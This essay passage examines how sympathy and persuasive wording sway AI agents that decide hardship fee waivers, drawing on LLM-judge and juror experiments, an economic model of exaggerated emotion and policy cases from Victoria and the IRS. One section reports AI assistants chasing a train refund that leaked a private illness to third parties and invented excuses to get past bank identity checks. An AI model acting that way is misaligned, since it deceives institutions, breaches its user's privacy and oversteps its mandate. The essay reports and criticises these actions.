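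Posner and Saran tested this in a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), using an experiment that other researchers had already run with judges. A driver injures his passenger in an accident in Kansas or Nebraska, and the court must decide which state's law applies. Some participants acted as judges in Wyoming, where the court follows a rule and applies the law of the state where the accident happened. Others acted as judges in South Dakota, where the court follows a standard and applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The experiment also varied how sympathetic the parties were.

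GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result every time, under both the rule and the standard, but some other models did not. In a blog post about the study, *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, Lawtee puts the accuracy of the 61 human judges at 52%. Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but they accept that a judge applying a standard may be using discretion the standard allows.

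GPT-5 applied the law more consistently than the judges, but the follow-up doesn't show that it was less sympathetic. Lawtee writes that sympathy influenced the judges. *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), which reports the original experiment, found no evidence of this. It also found at best weak evidence that the rule constrained judges more than the standard did.

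The result counts against the idea that any standard lets sympathy influence the decision. A possible reason is that South Dakota's standard is backed by a body of law that sets out what a judge should consider and, in this case, pointed to one answer. A card company that writes "genuine hardship" into its agent's instructions usually supplies no such guidance.

### Defendants who address the jury

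*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) tested newer models on a more open question. It had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without a statement from the defendant. A lawyer checked the cases, which were meant to be hard to decide. On average, the most common verdict in a case made up only 64.5% of its verdicts.

The statements ran to about 15 sentences and appealed for sympathy, justified the defendant's conduct, expressed remorse or combined these. In one case a woman has stabbed her partner during a fight. She tells the jury that he had threatened her for weeks, that she feared for her child and that she is "sorry beyond words". Wu scored each verdict for severity from 0 (not guilty) to 15 and calculated

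statement effect = severity without the statement − severity with it

so that a positive number means the statement helped. The table gives the results for five of the models.

| Model | Milder verdict | Harsher verdict | No change | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.0% | 5.3% | 79.7% | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 14.1% | 9.1% | 76.8% | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.8% | 9.0% | 82.2% | −0.11 |
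| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9% | 13.7% | 78.5% | −0.39 |
| Qwen3 | 11.2% | 18.9% | 69.9% | −0.59 |

Depending on the model, between 68% and 86% of verdicts stayed the same. The statements made 15 models harsher on average and five more lenient, but the mean effect across all 20 was only about −0.11 on the 15-point scale. GPT-5.5 changed its verdict in almost 18% of comparisons, though the harsher and more lenient changes nearly canceled out. Some of those changes may be random.

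Wu suggests that jurors may take an emotional appeal as a sign of guilt or inconsistency. When the woman says that her partner came at her with a bottle and she "reacted", she gives the jury a reason to excuse her, but she also admits to the stabbing, which could explain part of the result. The statements changed both the content of the case and its emotional tone, so the results cannot separate the effect of pleading from the effect of admissions. A customer who asks for a waiver usually has no crime to admit. The models were also playing jurors with assigned backgrounds and politics, so their verdicts partly reflect the models' predictions of how such people would vote.

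### Victims rated as better people

Sympathy seems to have a larger effect when models judge a person instead of a case. People tend to regard a victim as more moral than an otherwise identical person who suffered no misfortune, which psychologists call the virtuous victim effect. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five models for this effect. In the first scenario, a student called Lucia is studying with classmates, and one of them, Ariana, borrows her iPad. Ariana returns it in one version and breaks it in the other, but Lucia behaves the same way in both. Each model rated Lucia's trustworthiness and moral character on 9-point scales, and Liu combined the ratings into one score, averaged over ten runs.

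| Rater | Lucia when nothing happens | Lucia as a victim | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1 | 8.0 | +1.9 |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | 6.5 | 7.9 | +1.4 |
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | 7.9 | 8.8 | +0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.7 | 7.4 | +0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8.2 | 8.7 | +0.5 |

In an earlier experiment with people, the difference was 0.5 points. DeepSeek matched that and the other four models exceeded it. But the human participants read a different story. Liu also used only one pair of stories for minor harm, so the ranking of the models could easily change with another pair.

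A second scenario, about a sexual assault, is harder to interpret. Two models gave the woman the maximum score of 9.0 even when nothing happened to her, so her score could not rise when she became a victim. Liu also reports that the models, unlike people, did not rate a victim lower if she had at first consented to intimacy. But only the two ChatGPT models gave usable ratings both with and without the initial consent, and both gave 9.0 each time. The other models often refused to answer. The reported increase of 1.1 points for Gemini doesn't match its listed scores, which rise from 6.9 to 9.0.

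Liu's results on character ratings do not contradict Posner and Saran's on rulings, because a judge can think well of a defendant and still uphold his conviction. Models in the kidney experiments likewise blamed patients for past drinking but mostly did not act on it. GPT-4o might have rated the sympathetic defendant more highly, if asked, without this affecting its decision.

Liu also asked models to make decisions that required choosing a figure, and irrelevant facts changed some of these figures considerably but had little effect on others. In a discrimination suit, the models awarded employees between 1.6 and 3.0 times as much when the employer was a prestigious company, while people award about three times as much. The larger awards may reflect an assumption that a famous company is richer, which some people would consider relevant to damages. In an embezzlement case, most models gave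 a doctor and a receptionist nearly the same sentence.

### What to expect when the instruction is an open standard

No experiment has varied both sympathy and the openness of the instruction for an agent that waives fees. The evidence from court cases suggests that sympathy will affect such an agent more when its instruction is an open standard than when it is a rule with definite conditions.

GPT-4o treated sympathy as legally irrelevant, but an agent told to help customers in "genuine hardship" cannot ignore it, because the misfortune that arouses sympathy is also what the agent has to assess. Models that divided aid money favoured people who had not caused their own need.

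In the war crimes appeal, GPT-4o had the facts in the file and only had to apply the law. An agent that hears about a lost job must also decide whether to believe it. Liu's composite score included trustworthiness. If a model trusts people more because something bad has happened to them, a claimant who describes her misfortune vividly may seem more honest than one who mentions it in passing. Whether higher ratings lead to more waivers is untested.

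More general research has also found that models are easier to persuade on subjective questions than on objective ones, according to earlier findings cited in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026). Posner's explanation of the models' formalism also implies that it would be limited to courts. In a lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said that AI learns the "official story" of law from judicial opinions, which give formal reasons and leave out the judges' real motives. Messages between companies and their customers are full of apologies and gestures of goodwill, so a model that imitates them may be much less strict.

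The results from Wu's mock jurors are the best reason to doubt the prediction. The jurors were deciding an open question, yet most of their verdicts did not change, and on average the verdicts became slightly harsher. Sympathetic pleading could therefore make an agent's decisions less predictable without making them more generous overall.

An experimenter could test the inference by giving an agent the same claims under both kinds of instruction, each told once in a sympathetic way and once neutrally, and calculating

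extra effect of openness = (sympathetic − neutral under the standard) − (sympathetic − neutral under the rule)

where each term is the share of claims granted. If the agent granted 60% of sympathetic versions and 45% of neutral ones under the standard, but 82% and 80% under the rule, the extra effect would be 13 points. As in any matched-guise test, the facts would have to stay the same in both versions.

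### Deserving cases that a rule leaves out

Indifference to sympathy can also lead to unfair refusals. Suppose a company's policy waives late fees after "job loss or a stay in hospital", and a customer pays late because her house burned down. A clerk would probably waive the fee, since the fire is the same sort of misfortune. An agent that treated the list as complete would refuse, which is the kind of failure Aristotle thought equity should correct.

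Ori Katz describes an experiment in which judges were more willing to cancel someone's credit-card debt if the money had been spent on caring for a sick relative than if it had been spent on a spring break trip. Favouring the more sympathetic debtor in this way is bias if the law makes the purpose of the spending irrelevant, but the same distinction would be sensible under a hardship policy.

Posner and Saran argue that the human judges' apparent weakness is really a strength, because it lets them depart from a rule that would produce a bad result. Their main evidence, quoted by Norton and Rapoport, a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, is that GPT-4o decided as students did. Unless students are better judges than professionals, they reason, GPT-4o must be the worse judge. This assumes that the judges were right to depart from precedent. The judges' written reasons give that assumption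 little support, since a judge who thought a defendant's circumstances justified an exception could have said so. A judge may leave out a reason because the law does not recognise it, but then nobody can check whether the reason was good.

Suttle and Lillis write that a decision-maker needs to be open to persuasion, but not so open that the more skilful advocate wins regardless of the merits. They test models on 15 appeals that divided the judges who heard them, and vary the quality of the advocates on each side. A company could adapt this test by having a strong and a weak writer argue for the same customer.

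Norton says she follows binding precedent on student loans even when she dislikes the result, but she may add a footnote explaining this and urge the higher court to reconsider. An agent could similarly refuse the waiver and pass the case to a person with authority to make an exception.

An auditor who measured only persuasiveness bias would miss the harm a strict agent does to deserving customers. Suppose 100 deserving customers have misfortunes that are not on the company's list, and half write movingly and half plainly. A strict agent refuses all 100 and shows no gap. A more sympathetic agent grants waivers to 40 of the 50 who write movingly and 20 of the 50 who write plainly. That is a gap of 40 percentage points, but the plain writers still get 20 more waivers than they would from the strict agent.

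## How claimants adapt: exaggerated emotion and appeals written by AI

If an agent grants more waivers to people who write movingly, other claimants have a reason to do the same. Customers tell each other what worked, and someone who would once have sent one plain sentence can ask a chatbot for four paragraphs expressing distress. Most of the experiments on language models used fixed texts, so they show how a model treats the messages it receives now, but not what claimants would send after learning from its decisions.

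### A model of exaggerated emotion

Yu, Xue and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *When Emotion AI Meets Strategic Users*, a theoretical paper about companies that use software to detect how upset customers are and compensate them accordingly. Yu's dissertation, *Algorithms and User Behaviors* (2023), contains an earlier version of the paper and sets out the mathematics.

The company moves first and commits to a rule that turns displayed emotion into compensation. Each customer then decides how upset to sound. She has two traits that the company cannot see. Her natural intensity, η, is how strongly she would express herself if nothing depended on it. Her gaming ability, γ, is how easily she can exaggerate. Displaying emotion x costs her (x − η)²/γ, so a little exaggeration is cheap and a lot is expensive. The detector reads x + e, where e is a random error, and the company pays

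y = β(x + e) + β₀

Here β is the weight on displayed emotion and β₀ is a fixed amount that everyone gets. The company wants y to match η, because overpaying wastes money and underpaying may lose the customer. The customer weighs the extra compensation against the cost of exaggerating, and her best choice is

x = η + mβγ

where m is half of what a unit of compensation is worth to her. She exaggerates more when the stakes are higher, when the company gives emotion more weight and when she is better at it.

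Two equally upset customers can therefore receive different amounts. Suppose m is 1, β is 0.5 and both customers have a natural intensity of 4, but their gaming abilities are 2 and 6. The first displays an intensity of 5 and the second 7, so the second gets one unit more. In general, the gap is mβ² times the difference in gaming ability. Halving the weight β cuts the gap to a quarter but also halves the company's response to real differences between customers.

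This gap resembles persuasiveness bias, except that in the model, the company should compensate customers for their natural emotion. In a hardship claim, someone who describes her job loss calmly may need the waiver as much as someone who is distraught, so basing waivers on natural emotion would be unfair to her even if no one exaggerated.

Yu finds that in a private channel, such as a phone call, a company always benefits from giving emotion some weight, even when customers exaggerate and no matter how inaccurate its emotion detector is. A small weight already helps the company tell customers apart, and at that weight the losses from exaggeration and detection errors are much smaller than the benefit. This can change if displays of anger also do damage elsewhere, for example in public reviews that put off other buyers. When that damage is large enough, the company does best to pay everyone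 the same.

Customers as a group lose because they put effort into exaggerating but receive the same average payment. The company expects the exaggeration and lowers the fixed amount to compensate. Customers who are naturally expressive and good at exaggerating still benefit. A calm, honest customer does worse than she would under equal payments, partly because the company has reduced her payment to offset exaggeration she did not commit.

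### Why a less accurate detector can help

When an emotion detector makes more random errors, the company gives displayed emotion less weight, so customers have less reason to exaggerate. The errors always hurt the company, but customers may gain more than it loses. Yu said in Texas McCombs' *How Can (A)I Help You?* that AI can create a "rat race" of emotional escalation if it reads emotion too well.

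In this invented example of the effect in Yu's equations, m is 1, natural intensity has a variance of 1, and gaming ability has an average of 3 and a variance of 1. The two traits are unrelated and the channel is private. The company chooses the weight that minimises its own loss, except in the last row, where a regulator caps the weight.

| Detector | Weight on emotion | Company's loss | Customers' average cost of exaggerating | Total |
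|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.59 | 0.29 | 1.04 | 1.33 |
| Errors with a variance of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 1.19 |
| No errors, weight capped at 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 1.06 |

The errors reduce the total loss from 1.33 to 1.19 when gaming ability averages 3. When it averages 1, exaggeration is less of a problem, and the same errors raise the total loss from 0.64 to 0.69. Errors also increase individual instability, because two customers who display the same emotion get different amounts. The cap reduces exaggeration just as much without this drawback. Yu also prefers limiting the use of emotional data to banning it, because a company that uses such data gives it more weight than is best for the company and its customers together.

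The model is not based on data, and it assumes that sounding more upset always increases what a claimant receives. Some of Wu's mock jurors returned harsher verdicts after emotional statements, so a claimant who exaggerates could harm her own case. A company that uses a language model also cannot set β directly. It can tell the agent to ignore tone, but it would need a matched-guise test to find out whether the agent does.

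### Six assistants and a late train refund

With a chatbot, exaggerating takes almost no effort, and an assistant that can send email may also choose what to claim. In October 2026 Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, published an experiment with six such assistants, which TechRadar described in *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund*. A simulated passenger had a £350 ticket from London to Glasgow for a train the operator cancelled. She had 28 days to claim a refund but asked her assistant for help a week after the deadline. She told it to "keep trying anything you think of" and said she would do nothing herself. Her instructions gave no reason for the delay, so the assistants had no hardship to plead unless they found or invented one.

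Claude Fable 5.1 learned from a private email that the passenger's mother was ill, and it told the train operator, the ticket seller, the bank and two ombudsmen. It also gave the illness as the reason for the late claim, a connection the passenger had never made. Gemini 3.8 Flash invented excuses for the passenger's failure to complete the bank's identity checks, saying first that she was abroad and later that she was in a remote place with poor phone reception.

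Other assistants relied more on persistence. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 50 of them to the office of one member of parliament. Claude Opus 5.5 sent eight in 12 simulated weeks. No assistant got the refund. All six asked the bank to reverse the payment, but after 152 messages the bank had not opened any disputes.

Each model ran only once, in one scenario, so the results cannot show which assistant is more honest or more persistent in general. *ИИ-агенты 15 дней добивались возврата $465 за билет и завалили письмами офис* (2026), a Russian account of the experiment, reports that the researchers intercepted every email and another AI model wrote the replies. The failed claims are therefore weak evidence of how a real company would respond. The system also prompted assistants to carry on after they had finished a run, which may have made them more persistent. TechRadar adds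 that Gemini recognised it was in a test after an error on a web form, which may have changed its later behaviour.

For hardship exceptions, the invented reasons matter more than the number of messages. A mother's illness is the kind of external cause that Lukk's models favored. The passenger asked for help with a refund and ended up with a false hardship claim in her name, which she might never have learned about. An agent can therefore receive a false story from an honest person. This weakens the argument that a compelling story is evidence of need, which assumes that false stories are harder to tell than true ones.

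A false reason changes the content of a claim, so an agent fooled by one is not showing persuasiveness bias. The outcome still depends on something other than need. If the refund had gone through, a passenger whose assistant invented a reason would have done better than one whose assistant used only what she had told it.

### Job applications written by different AI models

Even among honest assistants, some may get better results for their users than others. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tested this in hiring. For each of ten jobs, eleven models each wrote a cover letter for 50 candidates, 5,500 letters in total. Nine of the models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10 based on the letter, the CV or both. A candidate's CV stayed the same whichever model wrote the letter.

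When the evaluators saw only the letters, those written by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored an average of 0.45 points above the same candidate's mean. Letters by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that can run on a laptop, scored 0.53 points below it. When the evaluators also saw the CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points. When they saw only the CVs, the better-matched half of the candidates scored an average of 2.25 points higher than the other half, so qualifications affected scores far more than the writing tool did.

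The best tool also depended on whether evaluators saw the CV as well as the letter. GPT-4o-mini came second on letters alone but fell slightly below average when the CV was included. Some evaluators favoured their own writing. With the CV included, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own letters 0.22 points more than its average, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no such preference. A claimant might therefore gain if they happen to use the same model as the company.

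Small differences in scores can still change who gets through. Pagan and colleagues simulated a shortlist in which the 25 stronger candidates for a job all used one model and the 25 weaker ones all used another. When everyone used the same model, about two of the stronger candidates lost their places. In the worst of the 110 combinations, where the stronger candidates used Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2, another 1.8 lost theirs, roughly doubling the total.

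The evaluators mainly rewarded letters that closely matched the job advertisement, followed by letters that were easy to read. Matching the advertisement depends partly on content, because one letter may mention relevant experience that another leaves out. The results therefore show that the choice of tool affects the score of an equally qualified candidate, but not that wording alone is responsible.

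Something similar could easily happen with hardship claims. Companies may use the same kinds of models to read them, and Priest found that the choice of rewriting model affected the chance of a payment far more than the intended style did. Claims often arrive without anything like a CV, so they are more like the letters that evaluators read alone, for which the preferences were strongest. An assistant might also match its message to the company's hardship policy, as a good cover letter matches the job advertisement.

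However, nobody seems to have tested this. Pagan and colleagues measured scores, and a small change in a score may not turn a refusal into a waiver. A cover letter is also meant to show ability, whereas an agent that looks for fraud might distrust a hardship claim that fits the policy too neatly. An experimenter could test this by giving several assistants the same notes about a hardship, checking that they added no facts, and submitting their messages alongside one that a person wrote unaided.

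### Equal and unequal access to assistants

If all claimants used similar assistants, differences in delivery would shrink. In Yu's model, customers with the same gaming ability exaggerate by the same amount, so the company can subtract that amount from everyone's payment, and equally upset customers receive the same payment. The 6.9-point gain that Shin and colleagues estimated for AI-written bank complaints would then no longer give some customers an advantage over others.

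Yu's model assumes that every message reflects the customer's own feelings, however exaggerated, but a message that a chatbot writes from a one-line request may not. Pagan and colleagues cite research by Galdin and Silbert on the hiring site Freelancer.com, which found that widespread AI use made written applications much less informative. As a result, employers hired the most able workers 19% less often. A company that can no longer learn much from hardship messages might likewise start refusing people it would once have helped. Even if claimants used similar assistants, individual instability would remain because the wording would still vary.

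Access to AI help is currently far from equal. ConsumerAffairs reports a survey of 1,000 US consumers by Capacity, which sells customer-service automation and so has an interest in showing high demand. Of those surveyed, 55% had used AI to help with a customer-service request and 35% had used an AI agent to handle one. Among Gen Z and millennials, 49% had used an agent. If these figures are roughly right, nearly half of consumers have never had AI help with such a request, and older people are less likely to have used an agent.

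Whether a claimant uses AI probably matters more than which assistant they use. Pagan and colleagues compared only AI-written letters, but they cite a study by Xu and others in which models preferred résumés they had written to human-written ones 67% to 82% of the time. Pagan and colleagues also argue that poorer applicants are at a disadvantage because they are limited to small models that run on their own computers. That seems too pessimistic, since several leading chatbots have free versions, though paying customers often get stronger models or higher usage limits.

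AI assistants also affect who asks and who keeps asking. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* describes a working mother who used to skip returns because they were too much trouble. She now gives them to an agent called Fo, and says it got her $250 back. Assistants could likewise help people who would otherwise never ask for a waiver. In Capacity's survey, 58% said they would be more likely to push back after a refusal if they were using AI. When an agent's answer can change from one attempt to the next, that persistence would favour people with assistants.

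CBS News reports that Amazon, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase have banned AI agents from carrying out transactions for customers. United's ban covers booking flights, according to Afar's *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*. Neale Mahoney, an economist at Stanford University, told CBS News that companies block agents because agents make it harder to increase revenue. Companies also have better reasons to block them. For example, a bank would put its customers' money at risk if it let an assistant like Gemini's talk its way past identity checks.

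Such bans are unlikely to make decisions about hardship fairer. A customer can still ask a chatbot for a moving message and paste it into the company's form herself, so she keeps the advantage of a persuasive appeal. The ban mainly affects people who need an assistant to handle the whole request, perhaps because they are ill or find forms difficult. Wajo, the company behind Fo, says its human staff can step in when an institution blocks agents, but this helps only people who have access to such a service.

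## Replacing discretion with entitlements and fixed questions

Persuasive appeals matter less when fixed rules decide more of the outcome. If a company waives a late fee for everyone who meets a stated condition, an eloquent appeal gains a customer nothing, whether she or her chatbot writes it. The Australian state of Victoria and the US tax authority have both replaced some case-by-case judgements with rules of this kind, though not because of persuasiveness bias. The official reviews do not compare fluent people with plain-spoken ones. They are more informative about how many people a rule reaches, what it costs and whom it leaves out.

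### Who was "in hardship" in Victoria

Before 2019, electricity and gas retailers in Victoria, Australia, had to offer payment plans and run hardship programs for households that could not pay their bills, but a household could join a hardship program only if its retailer judged it to be "in hardship". *Supporting Customers, Avoiding Labels* (2016), a report by the state's regulator, the Essential Services Commission, examined how this worked.

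The Commission found no objective definition of hardship. It surveyed nine retailers, which together supplied about 96% of households. Five relied mainly on what a customer said she could afford to repay. The other four wanted details of her income and spending, and customers reluctant to give them risked getting no further help. Retailers also tried to distinguish customers who could not pay from those who could but did not intend to, which is largely a judgement of character. When arranging a payment plan, staff commonly worked through an internal list of options until the customer accepted one, and she typically did not know what else was on it. This procedure probably favoured customers who turned down the early offers.

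The share of customers in hardship programs ranged from 0.1% at one retailer to 1.2% at another, which the Commission attributed to the retailers' own policies. In 2013–14 retailers disconnected 58,503 customers for not paying, the most the Commission had ever recorded. About 72% of them had not previously been on a payment plan or in a hardship program. Customers who entered a program often fell further into debt, with the average debt rising from A$947 on entry to A$1,074. Yet the Commission found no widespread breach of the rules, because the rules left the important decisions to the retailers. Retailers also had a financial reason to keep people out, since they could not disconnect anyone in a program.

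The Commission's remedy was to stop asking why a customer could not pay. Causes such as illness or job loss are personal and hard to establish, but it sorted the resulting payment difficulties into five types:

| Type | Customer's position | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| A | Cannot pay the next bill | None yet |
| B | Has missed a bill | Just begun |
| C | Is repaying, but more slowly than agreed | Falling |
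| D | Pays only for current use | Steady |
| E | Does not cover current use | Growing |

According to the Commission, a retailer can identify the type from three figures it already holds: what the customer has to pay, what she has paid and what she owes. Type A looks like an exception, because a retailer can hardly know that a customer is about to miss her first payment unless she tells it.

### What the new entitlements changed

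The Payment Difficulty Framework took effect in January 2019, after further changes to the 2016 proposals. Customers who want to avoid falling behind can change the size or timing of their payments. According to the Essential Services Commission's *Payment difficulty framework implementation review 2022* (2022), the help for those already in debt includes a payment plan, advice on the cost of future energy use and help to apply for a government grant. Customers who cannot afford even their current use can also get help to find a cheaper tariff and use less energy, and they can pause repayment of the debt for up to six months while paying part of each new bill.

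Retailers disconnected around 5,400 customers a quarter in 2019, according to the Essential Services Commission's *Payment difficulty framework implementation review* (2021). That rate was 63% lower than in 2013–14. More customers were also getting help than before 2019. The framework may not account for the whole drop in disconnections, because other rules changed in the more than five years between the two figures. For example, a 2015 law doubled the daily compensation that retailers owe for a wrongful disconnection.

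Average debts rose. The help may have been inadequate, or customers whom retailers would once have cut off may have stayed connected and kept running up bills. In the second case, rising debt would be partly a side effect of success, but the published averages cannot separate the two explanations.

Customers also did not always receive what they were entitled to. The state's energy and water ombudsman (EWOV) reported in *Missing the Mark* (2020) that disconnections had fallen dramatically but too many vulnerable customers still missed out, and it blamed the retailers' culture. The retailers' association, the Australian Energy Council, disagreed, arguing in *The difficulty is in the detail* (2022) that retailers had by and large done an excellent job. The regulator, the Essential Services Commission, concluded in its *Payment difficulty framework implementation review 2021* that customers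 who could pay for their current use benefited most. It also found that the quality of a retailer's contact with a customer affected her outcome, even though the law fixed what she was owed.

Most other Australian states follow a national framework in which retailers still run hardship programs. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Review of payment difficulty protections in the NECF* (2025) found a persistent gap in assistance under that framework, along with inconsistent information for customers. Victoria's old problems were therefore not unique to the state, but this does not prove that its solution would work elsewhere.

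### First-time penalty relief from the US tax authority

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) charges penalties for filing or paying late. For years it waived them for taxpayers with a clean record over the previous three years, under a policy called First Time Abate. The test used only the taxpayer's record, so how well they argued should have made no difference. But taxpayers had to ask for the waiver, and the IRS did not widely publicise it, according to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA).

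TIGTA's *Penalty Abatement Procedures Should Be Applied Consistently to All Taxpayers* (2012) estimates that about 1.45 million taxpayers qualified for relief for the 2010 tax year but did not receive it. They were charged more than $181 million, or about $125 each. Uptake was still low in 2025. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *A Long-Awaited Taxpayer Win* (2026) reports that nearly 220,000 taxpayers received the waiver that fiscal year and estimates that over 1.5 million would have received it if it had been automatic. By these figures, only about one in seven did. The estimate comes from an office inside the IRS that had campaigned for automatic relief, but the earlier audit also found that many eligible taxpayers went without it.

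Bloomberg Law's *IRS to Provide Automatic Penalty Relief Next Filing Season* (2025) quotes Erin Collins, who heads that office, describing those who missed out as overwhelmingly "lower income folks". This is the inequality in who asks for exceptions that Lareau and Calarco observed in families and schools, but on a national scale.

In July 2026 the IRS (2026) announced that it would make the relief automatic. Under the new Automatic Exemption from Penalty, the IRS checks the taxpayer's last three years while processing the return and does not charge the penalty if she qualifies. The change begins with returns for the 2025 tax year and replaces First Time Abate for eligible returns due from 1 January 2027. Taxpayers must still request relief for some earlier returns.

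The exemption goes to people with a good record, regardless of need. Someone who has struggled to pay for years does not qualify and must instead show "reasonable cause", meaning that she took ordinary care but circumstances beyond her control prevented her from complying. She has to request that relief and explain why she did not comply, so a persuasive account may still help her.

Automatic relief can also use up a claimant's only exemption before they need it. Suppose a taxpayer files late in year 1 because she is in hospital, and again in year 3 because she forgets. She could have claimed reasonable cause in year 1 and kept the exemption for year 3. If the IRS applies the exemption automatically in year 1, she can't use it in year 3. The Taxpayer Advocate Service calls this unfair and wants the IRS to let taxpayers substitute one ground for the other. An AI agent that waives one fee a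 year could cause the same problem by using the waiver on a fee that the company should have cancelled anyway.

### A standard offer

A card company could waive one late fee a year for every customer who has otherwise paid on time, without waiting to be asked. The agent would check the company's own account records, so neither how a customer writes nor a lie about her payment history could affect the result.

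The IRS figures are good evidence that such an offer reaches more people, which also makes it cost more. If 10,000 customers qualify for a $30 waiver and one in seven gets it on request, the company gives up about $43,000, compared with $300,000 if it waives the fee for all of them. Some of that money goes to people who merely forgot to pay, and a customer who knows her first late fee will be waived has less reason to pay on time. A company might respond by tightening the test until it excludes many people in real difficulty.

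### The same questions for every claimant

Where the records do not settle a claim, the agent could ask every claimant the same few questions before it offers anything:

- What happened? Job loss, illness, bereavement, damage to your home, or something else?
- When did it happen?
- Has your income fallen or have your costs risen, and by roughly how much?
- When could you pay the rest of what you owe?

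Fixed questions would help people who leave out important facts because they do not know the facts matter. The agents tested by Ng and colleagues handled complaints better when they had the customer's whole story from the start, which fairly directly supports asking first. But questions alone may not stop a model from reacting to wording, and they did not in the medical tests by Gourabathina and colleagues.

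Questions can also become a barrier, as the Victorian retailers' forms on income and spending did. Each one takes effort to answer and may feel intrusive, so the agent should not ask for anything it can look up. A false claimant can also see from fixed questions which answers are available, so an assistant willing to invent a mother's illness could select that option.

The obvious defence is to demand proof, but honest people may not have the right document. A welfare charity told the Essential Services Commission that two energy retailers routinely refused vulnerable customers who had no government health care card, although the card was not the only way to qualify. Checking everyone is seldom worthwhile for small sums either. If a share f of claims is false, each is worth A and a check costs c, then checking can save money only when

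f × A > c

With a $30 fee and 20% of claims false, a perfect check would save the company at most $6 per claim on average. The company would do better to accept small claims on the claimant's word, limit how often anyone can make them, and ask for documents only for larger sums.

### Deciding from the recorded answers

The agent could hold the conversation, record the answers as dates, amounts and categories, and pass only those to whatever makes the decision. An ordinary program could then apply the company's rule, and would give the same result every time for the same record. The chance of a grant becomes

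P(grant | need, telling) = Σ P(record | need, telling) × P(grant | record)

where Σ adds up the possible records. The second factor no longer depends on the telling, so any persuasiveness bias must come from the first. Suppose the agent correctly records a job loss for 95% of fluent claimants and 85% of plain-spoken ones, and the company grants 90% of correctly recorded claims and 20% of the others. Fluent claimants then succeed 86.5% of the time and plain-spoken ones 79.5%. The gap is 7 points, although the decision-maker never saw a word that either group wrote.

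Priest's style standardisation is the closest thing to a test of this design. It had mixed results, but the models still read free text. A date or a ticked box gives the decision-maker far less to react to, so it is reasonable to expect a better result from fixed questions, but none of the experiments on service agents tried them.

A short record can also leave out details that matter, as GPT-4's summaries of patients' answers may have done. The agent should show the claimant what it has recorded and let her correct it before anyone decides. The company also needs a separate way to notice that a customer is in distress, since a list of dates will not show it.

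### Comparing equal cases

A US government task force proposed in 1988 that in penalty decisions "a particular set of facts should give rise to the same outcome" no matter who decides. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Civil Penalty Administration* (2024) uses this standard to criticize today's IRS. A company can apply it to an AI agent by grouping claims with the same recorded cause, amount and payment history, then checking whether approval rates within each group differ between long and short messages or between phone and chat.

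TIGTA compared the IRS's decisions with the agency's stated test and found the 1.45 million missed taxpayers. TIGTA (2026) later examined whether an automatic pandemic-era waiver had gone only to eligible people. Both audits needed a definite test. Auditors can't count the people who wrongly missed out on relief for "genuine hardship" until someone defines the term.

An agent that applies a fixed rule to recorded answers will pass this comparison even if it records the answers badly. The auditor should therefore also compare a sample of records with the original messages, and regularly submit matched plain and moving versions of invented claims. Invented claims can also test for gaps between groups that company logs cannot show, because companies often do not know a customer's education or ethnic background. The main drawback is the number of claims needed, because small gaps show up only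 in large samples.

### Which decisions to leave to a person

Whoever writes the rule will fail to foresee some deserving cases, such as the customer whose house burned down. For example, the IRS for years automatically penalized individuals who were late in reporting a large gift or inheritance from abroad, even if they attached an explanation. Between 2018 and 2021 it charged an average of 1,016 of these penalties a year and cancelled 688, or 68%, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service. The average penalty for people with incomes of $400,000 or less was over $235,000. In October 2024 the IRS announced that it had ended the practice for gifts and inheritances.

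Automation caused much more harm here than in first-time relief because it imposed a loss instead of removing one. A company can therefore let an agent grant claims that fit the rule, but should be much more cautious about letting it refuse other claims. Claims marked "something else" could go to an employee authorized to make exceptions.

Persuasion can then influence decisions again, because staff can be swayed just as the Brisbane bus drivers and the mock jurors at Duke were. Two precautions would limit this. The agent should refer every claim outside the rule, whether or not the customer objects, because otherwise only customers who argue will reach a person. Staff should also record the reason for each exception so that the company can add common ones to the rule. If house fires come up repeatedly, for example, adding them would mean that later claimants don't have to describe theirs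 well to get an exception.

The Victorian regulator gave retailers broad discretion so that they could innovate and fit their help to each customer, but after ten years it found that outcomes were inconsistent. This is a strong argument against leaving the whole decision open, but a weaker one against a limited power to depart from a rule, with each departure recorded.

### When a style effect breaks the law in the UK

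Under section 19 of the UK's Equality Act 2010, indirect discrimination occurs when an organisation applies the same practice to everyone, the practice puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and the organisation cannot show that the practice is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. The organisation does not have to intend to discriminate. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the Supreme Court added that claimants must show that a practice disadvantages their group but need not explain why.

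An agent that grants fewer waivers to people who write in Nigerian Pidgin or imperfect English could therefore discriminate indirectly by race, which in the Act includes nationality and national origin. One that penalises spelling mistakes could disadvantage people with dyslexia, and service providers must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled customers. Class and education are not protected characteristics, so a gap like the one Priest found between high-status and low-status writing would be unlawful only if it also disadvantaged people who share a protected characteristic. Inconsistent decisions that show no pattern between groups are not indirect discrimination, even if they are arbitrary.

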